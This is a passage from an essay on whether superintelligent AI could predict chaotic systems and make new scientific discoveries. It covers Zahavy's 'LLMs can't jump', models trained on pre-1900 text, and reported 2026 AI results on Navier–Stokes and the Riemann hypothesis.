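Here $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. Its inverse, the Lyapunov time, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ Lyapunov times. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 6.9. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* describes this dependence on the initial error as "logarithmically weak".

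How much that matters depends on the system, as some commonly quoted Lyapunov times show.

| System | Lyapunov time | Gained by measuring 1,000 times more precisely |
|---|---|---|
| The planets' orbits | 5 million years | 35 million years |
| The tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion | 36 days | 8 months |
| Some oscillating chemical reactions | 5.4 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Some oscillations in fluids | 2 seconds | 14 seconds |

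In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a bumper, and nobody can predict which way the ball will go next. Starting with a thousandth of that uncertainty would make about four more bounces predictable.

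The formula is only a rough guide. According to the review *Predictability*, the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ averages over large fluctuations and strictly describes only infinitely small errors, while real errors have a definite size. *Predictability in the large* explains that in systems that mix fast and slow processes, such as the atmosphere, the time limit may be unrelated to $\lambda$, so forecasters have to find it in other ways. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the limit for weather at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

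Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurement. Forecasters can still often predict averages when they can't predict individual events, so we know that July will be warmer than January in London. But in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, and whether this makes whole brains unpredictable is an open question. GPT-4's good forecasts of survey experiments don't settle this, because they were about averages over many people.

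*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that one could make the same argument against human intelligence, yet people run airlines in the same chaotic world. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter added that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events. Both objections are sound. A pinball player, for example, watches the ball and moves the flippers when it comes near, without forecasting 12 bounces.

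But the player succeeds by observing. *Predictability in the large* includes a rough argument that tracking a chaotic system requires new information as fast as errors grow, which for pinball would be about 2.3 bits per bounce. Intelligence can make up for a poor forecast if it keeps getting measurements, but a system that only simulates gets none.

### Proofs, proteins and patients

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties. A valid proof settles a question whatever the universe is like, and it doesn't depend on measurements that could be slightly wrong. The remaining difficulty is the effort of finding the proof. The recent proof of blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes problem is an example, but it is a result about the equations, which do not represent the molecules that make up real water. Learning what water does in such extreme conditions will require observing real water.

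DeepMind's AlphaFold, which people often cite as proof that computation can replace laboratory work, learned from laboratory measurements. It predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, mostly by passing X-rays through protein crystals, and on large collections of sequences that biologists had read from living things. Physicists had known the relevant laws of quantum mechanics since the 1920s, but calculating the shapes of most proteins from them would have taken too much computation. AlphaFold avoided that calculation by using regularities it found in the measurements.

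DeepMind has used AlphaFold, trained on those measurements, to release over 200 million predicted structures, more than a thousand for each measured one. AlphaFold also passed the kind of test that the Science 2.0 columnist asks for, in a regular competition whose organisers kept new measurements secret until the teams had submitted their predictions. Simulation could do as much elsewhere in biology if comparable data existed, but for most questions about how a drug changes a living body over months or years, nobody has collected anything like 170,000 clean examples.

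Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, is far more optimistic than most about what AI will do for medicine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Yet he accepts nearly all of these limits. He writes that cells and animals grow at their own speed, and that more intelligence doesn't help particle physicists who lack data. He also mentions chaos, and laws and institutions that slow things down. His forecast assumes that AI will design and direct real experiments, that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most of the progress, and that more talent could produce such discoveries much more often.

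Intelligence can speed up medicine even if each trial takes as long as before. Suppose one drug in ten succeeds in human trials. If better simulations raised that to one in two, researchers would need two attempts per success instead of ten. More effective drugs also need smaller trials. To detect reliably that a drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 18%, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group, but if it cuts the rate to 10%, about 200 are enough. Amodei similarly attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work.

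Ageing is a harder case. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a system far beyond the human level might not be able to cure it. A treatment meant to add twenty healthy years would take decades to test directly. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological marker of ageing, such as a blood test, that would show within months whether a treatment was working. But researchers would first have to show that people whose marker improves live longer, which they can learn only from people who have already grown old or from new patients they follow for years.

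## Could a language model invent a theory as new as relativity?

Albert Einstein completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in 1915. Nobody could have deduced it from Newton's physics, because its starting assumptions contradict Newton's. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind uses "jump" to mean coming up with such assumptions, and argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if somebody gave it the right assumptions. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted his essay as *Position: LLMs can't jump*.

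### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy borrows a classification of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A wet lawn can illustrate all of it.

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain wets lawns and it rained last night, so the lawn is wet.
- Induction derives a rule from many cases. The lawn was wet after each of the last fifty rainy nights, so rain wets lawns.
- Abduction proposes an explanation for something observed. The lawn is wet this morning, so perhaps it rained.

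Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. The abduction about the lawn fails if somebody left a sprinkler on.

In a letter to Maurice Solovine, Einstein described science as a cycle in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces their consequences and compares these with experience. Zahavy equates the jump with abduction, which means inferring an explanation from evidence. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent one nobody has put into words.

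His confidence in their deduction looks justified. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of less than $3, and some of its apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in the physicists' solutions. The problems required only known methods. It failed to find the differential equation behind a given curve, but that problem was ambiguously worded and no other model solved it either.

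Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, concede less than Zahavy. They accept that models do well on multiple-choice tests of abduction, often close to human level, but argue that models only appear to abduce. They say models reproduce patterns of explanation from human writing and don't check their explanations against reality. That is a good reason not to trust an unchecked explanation. A hypothesis can still be true and new wherever it came from, though, and scientists can test it in a laboratory. For superintelligence, it matters more whether models can propose good explanations that people have missed.

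### Was there too little error to learn from?

Training changes a model's parameters in response to errors, and Zahavy argues that Newton's theory of gravity made almost none. Its one known failure concerned Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun drifts slowly around its orbit. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts that this drift was about 43 arcseconds per century larger than astronomers could explain. Mercury travels some 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, so the error was less than one part in ten million. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a system that learned by reducing its errors would have done the same, since so small an error gave no reason to rebuild physics.

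The average error was indeed tiny, but it was much larger than the uncertainty of the measurements. Suppose that uncertainty was two arcseconds per century. A theory that explains the drift then fits the observations better than one that doesn't by

$$\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{43}{2}\right)^2 \approx 333 \text{ bits}$$

If the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, as in the earlier example of the falling apple, a learner that weighs fit to the data against program length should strongly prefer general relativity to Newton's theory without Vulcan.

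A new theory's main competitors are simple repairs to Newton's theory, and the data, though scarce, could rule out the obvious ones. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. That would account for Mercury's drift by changing one number, which takes far fewer bits to specify than a new theory. Measurements of the Moon's motion later counted against Hall's law. Another repair was a proposed planet, Vulcan, but astronomers who searched for it during eclipses did not find it.

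Zahavy's own history also shows that the error helped Einstein recognise the right theory, although it had not prompted him to look for a new one. By the summer of 1915, Einstein knew that the theory he had drafted in 1913 did not explain Mercury's orbit. That November, his revised equations did.

The search began because Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly across any distance, contradicted Einstein's special relativity of 1905, which allows nothing to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice such a conflict, much as it finds a bug in a program. He even counts proposing a field theory of gravity, modelled on electromagnetism, as deduction. But he doubts that logical consistency is enough to pick the right axioms.

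He is right that consistency would not have been enough. By 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity. In his theory the Sun does not bend light, and Mercury's orbit drifts about seven arcseconds per century in the wrong direction. A program that searched for consistent theories might well have found Nordström's first. To reject it, the program would have needed the measurements of Mercury's orbit that were already available.

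### Discovery as compression

Zahavy mainly argues against a view he attributes to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that scientific discovery is a search for shorter descriptions of what we observe. On this view, the pleasure of discovery depends on how quickly observations become simpler to the observer. Progress can then mean lowering the same kind of total that Finzi and colleagues minimise, which is the length of the theory plus the number of bits needed to record the data using it. A shorter theory can be progress even if it fits the data no better than the old one. For example, Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four short equations. The equations also implied waves that nobody had yet detected, and these later made radio possible.

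A defender of compression can therefore say that Einstein was compressing physics by unifying gravity and inertia. Zahavy replies that a theory's simplicity is often visible only in hindsight. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the final equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. They published ten complicated equations instead and lost two years. Curved geometry made the theory more complex before making it simpler, so Zahavy expects a system driven by compression to settle for a repair such as Vulcan.

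This objection holds for a search that accepts only changes that immediately shorten the description. But a search can keep a longer theory for a while to see where it leads, much as a chess program considers sacrificing a piece. Scarce data therefore don't rule out a search for simpler theories. The harder problem is that there are astronomically many possible theories, so a program needs some idea of where to look.

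Scientists may get that idea from their convictions. Ian Leslie, responding to Zahavy in his newsletter The Ruffian, points out that Michael Faraday expected separate forces to share an underlying unity partly because he believed God had made nature orderly. Leslie compares such beliefs to search heuristics. This comparison supports Zahavy's historical account but weakens Zahavy's conclusion, because a developer can tell a program to look for unified theories without giving it religious beliefs.

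The argument is stronger against pretraining alone, which rewards accurate prediction but not short theories. Asimov Press argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly without ever discovering radio. Similarly, the orbit network fitted ellipses without learning Newton's law. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the original orbit experiment, would judge models on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on prediction, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature (Zhang [张], 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). Developers could do this within the current recipe by changing what reinforcement learning rewards, but they would need a reliable way to score theories.

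### The falling observer and the accelerating lift

Einstein's route to general relativity began in 1907 with what he called the happiest thought of his life, that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity and that anything they let go of stays beside them.

He also imagined a physicist in a closed lift that is far from any planet and accelerating steadily upwards. If the physicist lets go of a coin and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment. From inside, they seem to fall with the same acceleration, as they would in an airless room on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent. This equivalence principle became a foundation of his theory.

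The principle has consequences that nobody had observed. Suppose a beam of light crosses a lift that is three metres wide and accelerates at $g = 9.8$ metres per second squared. While the light crosses, the lift moves up, so the beam meets the far wall slightly lower than it would otherwise, by

$$\frac{g}{2}\left(\frac{3\text{ m}}{c}\right)^2 \approx 5 \times 10^{-16}\text{ m}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, it must bend light too.

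Zahavy thinks the crucial step was physical. In his account, Einstein recognised that the sensation he imagined in the lift matched his remembered sensation of weight before he had words for the idea. Einstein did report that words played little part in his thinking. A language model has never felt anything fall, and Zahavy compares it to someone who rearranges Chinese characters by following a rulebook without understanding them.

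Einstein may have thought this way, but that doesn't show that the discovery required a body. The beam in the lift shifts by less than a third of the width of a proton, which nobody could feel. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had shown by measurement that gravity accelerates different materials equally to within one part in a billion, and nobody can feel that either. Physicists had published such results in words and numbers.

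A written version of the thought experiment can contain everything the argument uses. All bodies fall with the same acceleration under gravity, and loose objects in an accelerating lift appear to do the same, so nobody in the lift could tell gravity from acceleration by dropping things. Einstein's leap was to suppose that no other experiment could tell them apart either, including one with light. Neither sensation nor logic could justify this, so physicists had to test it. Picturing the lift may have made the guess easier to think of. If so, a model without mental images would be slower to reach it, but not necessarily unable to.

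### Would a better simulator supply the leap?

Zahavy proposes building a physically consistent world model in which an AI could run such experiments itself. He thinks video generators such as Google's Veo show an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in their training videos. Google's Genie goes further because it responds to actions, so an agent could in principle cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens. Zahavy hopes future versions will simulate consistent physics underneath the images.

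An agent that dropped many objects in many simulated lifts might notice that gravity and acceleration affect them in the same way. But a typical Newtonian simulator would draw a beam of light as bent inside an accelerating lift and straight inside a lift standing on a planet. The agent would then conclude that gravity and acceleration are different, which is the opposite of what Einstein proposed. To reach Einstein's idea, it would have to distrust its simulator on this point. Zahavy suggests that an AI might need strong beliefs about how the world should be structured, and such a belief could perhaps give the agent a reason for that distrust, which a more realistic simulator would not.

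Genewein and colleagues raise a related worry that a system trained on human writing may not be able to form new concepts from raw data, because the writing already divides the world into concepts such as force, mass and temperature. Children and scientists form new concepts this way when they learn from things nobody has described to them.

This barrier may not be permanent. Models can generate data by acting in simulations and in the real world, which could both make up for a shortage of text and give them material that human concepts have not already organised. AlphaZero shows that a neural network can form useful abstractions without human examples. But raw data do not guarantee good abstractions, as the orbit network showed. A system that learned only from raw data would also have to rediscover centuries of science before it could add to it, so the best source of new concepts is probably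 a mixture of human text and raw data.

### Does one discovery show a structural limit?

The history of general relativity shows only how one person invented one theory. To show that language models are structurally incapable of inventing such a theory, Zahavy would need an argument that covers every way of arriving at one and every way of training a model. Taken literally, the claim is false, because the equivalence principle can be stated in a sentence and a language model can produce any sentence. If there is a limit, it must be in how likely a model is to propose the right new axiom and how well it can tell that axiom from the millions of bad ones.

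The evidence on that question has changed since January 2026. Zahavy says the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, already require an abductive leap. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The hidden rules combine familiar ideas such as symmetry and counting, so solving the puzzles is still far from inventing a new physics. Zhang also reports that Mullainathan sees real conceptual progress in an AI's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI introduced small new abstractions while combining ideas from the existing literature.

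Judging which puzzles deserve years of work may be harder. John Sous, a Yale physicist, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But he says interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. Zahavy's argument is most persuasive as a description of this weakness in present systems, but it gives little reason to doubt that more training or a different reward could reduce it.

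### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. As El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes it, developers would train a model on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. Hassabis would regard success as proof of human-level AI, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*.

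Einstein published the link between gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he published a calculation of how the Sun should bend light. A model trained on text up to 1911 could therefore have read the idea that Zahavy considers the hardest part, so the test would mainly examine whether it could work out the remaining mathematics. Testing whether a model could reach that idea on its own would require training data that ends before 1907.

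Several small teams have started building models of this kind. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained the model first on 22 billion tokens of old text and then on physics books. He next used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

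Zhang reports that the model mostly failed. It imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Once, when asked about the photoelectric effect, it generated an answer in which light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's idea of light quanta. But Newton had also thought of light as a stream of particles, and books from before 1900 discuss his theory at length, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. The model did not produce general relativity even when Hla described the accelerating lift to it.

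That failure is weak evidence about larger models. Hla's model has 3.29 billion parameters, and training it on 22 billion tokens took less than a thousandth of the computation used for Chinchilla. The amount of available text also limits how far anyone can scale such a model, because much less survives from before 1900 than exists today. A later version, *GPT-1905*, learned from about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers, but the most relevant physics papers of the time were often in German.

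The opposite problem is leakage, in which modern knowledge gets into the training. Libraries misdate books, and new editions of old works contain modern introductions. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that Hla's standard model was trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained a cleaner version as well. If only 0.01% of 40 billion tokens came from later books, the training data would include about 10,000 modern pages, and a single page on relativity could spoil the experiment. Reinforcement learning can also leak modern knowledge if the scorer gives higher marks to answers that resemble modern physics.

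Nick Levine and colleagues had the same problem with a model trained on text from before 1931. Zhang reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the model has 13 billion parameters, and the team's other experiments include measuring how unexpected later historical events are given its training text. That text includes relativity, so the model could only be tested on later discoveries.

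*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage systematically with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers ask a model about each event and measure how well it predicts a description of the event. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off reveals a leak. For the paper's model and similar ones, the descriptions became harder to predict around the cut-off date, but the change began shortly before it.

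*Lüshi-1840* (2026) found a similar "ramp, not a step" in a model of classical Chinese. The model's historical sources thin out after 1820 because scholars didn't compile the court chronicles of the next reign until 1856. The relativity test could have the same problem, since books often discuss a discovery years after it happens. A model with a cut-off of 1906 might know the physics of 1890 well but that of 1905 hardly at all, which would make finding relativity harder for it than it was for Einstein.

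### Hiding the answer from a modern model

Another approach is to test modern models on disguised discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and ask models to solve them.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much the names can matter. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival theories and asked which theory in each pair reinterpreted the existing physics. One pair was Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, which share much of their mathematics but differ about what it means. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the real names. When the researchers replaced the names, it scored 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

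The exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time because it recognised the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ whatever the researchers called the symbols. The test covered only five cases and a fairly small model, and choosing between two finished theories is much easier than inventing one. But it suggests that a model trained on many physics textbooks may recognise a disguised theory even when a person would not.

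In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a cleaner test, in which researchers ask a model about a discovery too recent for it to have read about. They could use the largest models available and would not need to filter old books. But they would have to run the test before the discovery reached the training data, and theories as new as relativity appear perhaps a few times in a century.

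## Which new problems have language models solved?

Language models can now solve most new problems of familiar kinds. In 2026 they helped settle several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. They have had fewer successes in laboratory science, and people did more of the work in those. It is doubtful whether any model has yet produced a new concept.

### New problems of a known kind

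ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In the foundation's own tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

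On the same day, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes observations to the model and sends its actions back to the game. The foundation uses the 62.7% for comparisons because the standard harness doesn't depend on which company made the model. The other harness includes features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's working text, which should matter most in long games. The extra 37 points therefore came from software around the model, and are a result of scaling only in the widest sense.

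FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose authors know the answers, so a computer can grade them. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026), Astra scored 97.6% on this version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they cannot explain such a large difference.

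### Open problems in mathematics

The number of failed attempts matters when judging results on open problems, and tests of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve provide an unusually clear count. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, the program produces a candidate solution, and an automatic score determines which programs the model tries to improve next. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the system on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that a specialist might have obtained any one of the results after a few months of work.

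In late 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the solution used methods from a different area of algebraic geometry than usual. Schmitt's paper labelled every paragraph as human- or AI-written and linked to the prompts. Other mathematicians had not yet reviewed the paper.

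In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the 80-year-old problem that Mullainathan had in mind. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs of points in a plane exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the proof language Lean, reported that by July people working with AI had submitted a formal version of the disproof, 1.2 million lines long.

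A counterexample can be much easier to check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 that July to find one to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture concerns functions $F$ that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. If a certain combination of the function's derivatives, the Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture says that another such function can undo $F$. To refute it, somebody needs a function and two different inputs, $a$ and $b$, such that

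$$\det J_F = c \neq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad F(a) = F(b)$$

$F$ has no inverse if two different inputs give the same output. A computer can check both conditions by multiplying out, even if nobody knows how the model produced $F$. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced the result on a Sunday afternoon and that other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning in London.

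In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in them, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that counts 377, most of them from a single prompt. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the strictest checks on many of the results. The release shows that a model can produce many new mathematical results with little human guidance, but it does not show what share of the model's attempts succeeded.

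### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

OpenAI's September proof of blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes problem is harder to credit to a model alone. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem for a year. They were building on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). On 1 September, amid rumours that Anthropic was close to a solution, OpenAI began using a powerful model and millions of dollars of computing on a group of problems. It announced its proof a week later.

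Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had independently solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, by a quite different method. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the model found that method without a hint.

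OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, but Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it can replace a faulty step with a valid one, so the theorem can be true even if the written proof is wrong.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described their written proof as readable but incomplete. Nobody outside the team had checked it when the Hindustan Times article *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared.

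### Is the Riemann hypothesis proved?

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for inputs $s$ greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which they picture as points on a plane. The hypothesis is that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the function equals zero lies on one vertical line. The positions of these points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 18 billion trillion primes below $10^{24}$, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number is off by less than 2.2 trillion.

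Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Eight days before, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such proof from an AI, and other mathematicians quickly answered them.

| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | They matched it to a statement that people had already written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. |
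| Does the code compile? | Andrew Sutherland at MIT, Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon and others compiled it on their own machines. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two comparison programs confirmed that it does, and the checkers found no additional unproven assumptions. |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one. |

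A perfect proof of the wrong statement would be worthless, so it matters that the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis existed over a year before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that statement. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, in a declaration quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

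Press reports conflict partly because some appeared before these checks. The introduction to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* calls the claim unverified, although the article quotes Sutherland as having verified the code. Other reports leave the judgment to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. Its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC it had made no decision about the prize.

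The hypothesis should count as proved. Several independent checkers would all have to miss a mistake, which is less likely than a few referees missing one in a long paper. The certificate covers the ordinary hypothesis, but Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version.

Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof, and neither does Alpöge. He said that a written version ran to over 250,000 unreadable pages, but later called that figure a joke. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objects that the question in mathematics is why something is true, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people had made progress by early December, cutting the code to 300,000 lines and, in one version,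 to 76,000.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, arithmetic in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a prime $p$, as hours do on a clock. In this arithmetic, the equation $y^2 = x^3 + x + 1$ has a finite number of solutions, and the counterpart implies that this number normally differs from $p$ by no more than about $2\sqrt{p}$.

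In outline, Stepanov's method counts solutions in three steps.

1. Construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. It must also have a repeated zero there, as $(x-3)^2$ has at 3.
2. Use derivatives to make sure of the repetition. If a polynomial and its first $m-1$ derivatives are all zero at a point, the zero there counts $m$ times.
3. Compare the total with the polynomial's degree, $d$. A polynomial cannot have more than $d$ zeros, counting repetitions, so the number of solutions, $N$, satisfies

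$$N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

If the degree is 10,000 and every zero counts 100 times, for example, there can be at most 100 solutions.

This doesn't carry over to whole numbers, because the second step needs derivatives. We can differentiate $x^2$, which changes as $x$ changes, but not the number 9. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he replaced the derivatives with a chain of transformations and that Claude calculated how long the chain had to be. He also warns there that his description of Claude's part comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

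On this account, the discovery was mainly a new combination and involved nothing like a simulated experiment. An old strategy lacked one part. Alpöge supplied a replacement for it, and Claude filled in an enormous argument that uses much of modern number theory. Lean could then check the argument, which no person could read in full.

Alpöge contributed a lot. He had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, and he steered Claude for at least several weeks, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he hasn't disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used, so outsiders cannot tell how many attempts failed.

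In August, Anthropic reported that an internal version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had instead produced a weaker result, which raised a proven lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The full proof followed about three months later.

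### Discoveries tested in the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026). If so, Claude may have contributed usefully to the discovery, but it did not start from published knowledge alone.

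José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini model, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its leading hypothesis was that the DNA picks up tails from various viruses, which lets it enter different bacteria. The team had confirmed this in experiments but not yet published it. However, *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (New Scientist, March 2025) reported that the system had received an earlier paper by the team that described the DNA taking tails from viruses. The system still had to make the last step, but it was much smaller than the headlines suggested.

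Google and Yale University trained a language model with 27 billion parameters on the activity of genes in single cells, written as text. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Google, October 2025) describes how the researchers used it to simulate the effects of over 4,000 drugs on how visible tumour cells are to the immune system. They wanted a drug that would increase this visibility only when a weak immune signal was already present. The model picked out silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In laboratory tests on a type of human cell absent from the model's training data, the drug and a low dose of the signal together raised a measure of this visibility by about 50%.

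This is a success for simulation, because the model predicted the effect of an intervention that nobody had tried and the experiment confirmed it. But people chose the question and designed the comparison, and one confirmed prediction isn't enough to estimate how often the model's other predictions would be right. The effect was also shown only in cells in a dish, and most drugs that work there fail in patients.

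### Why the successes cluster in mathematics

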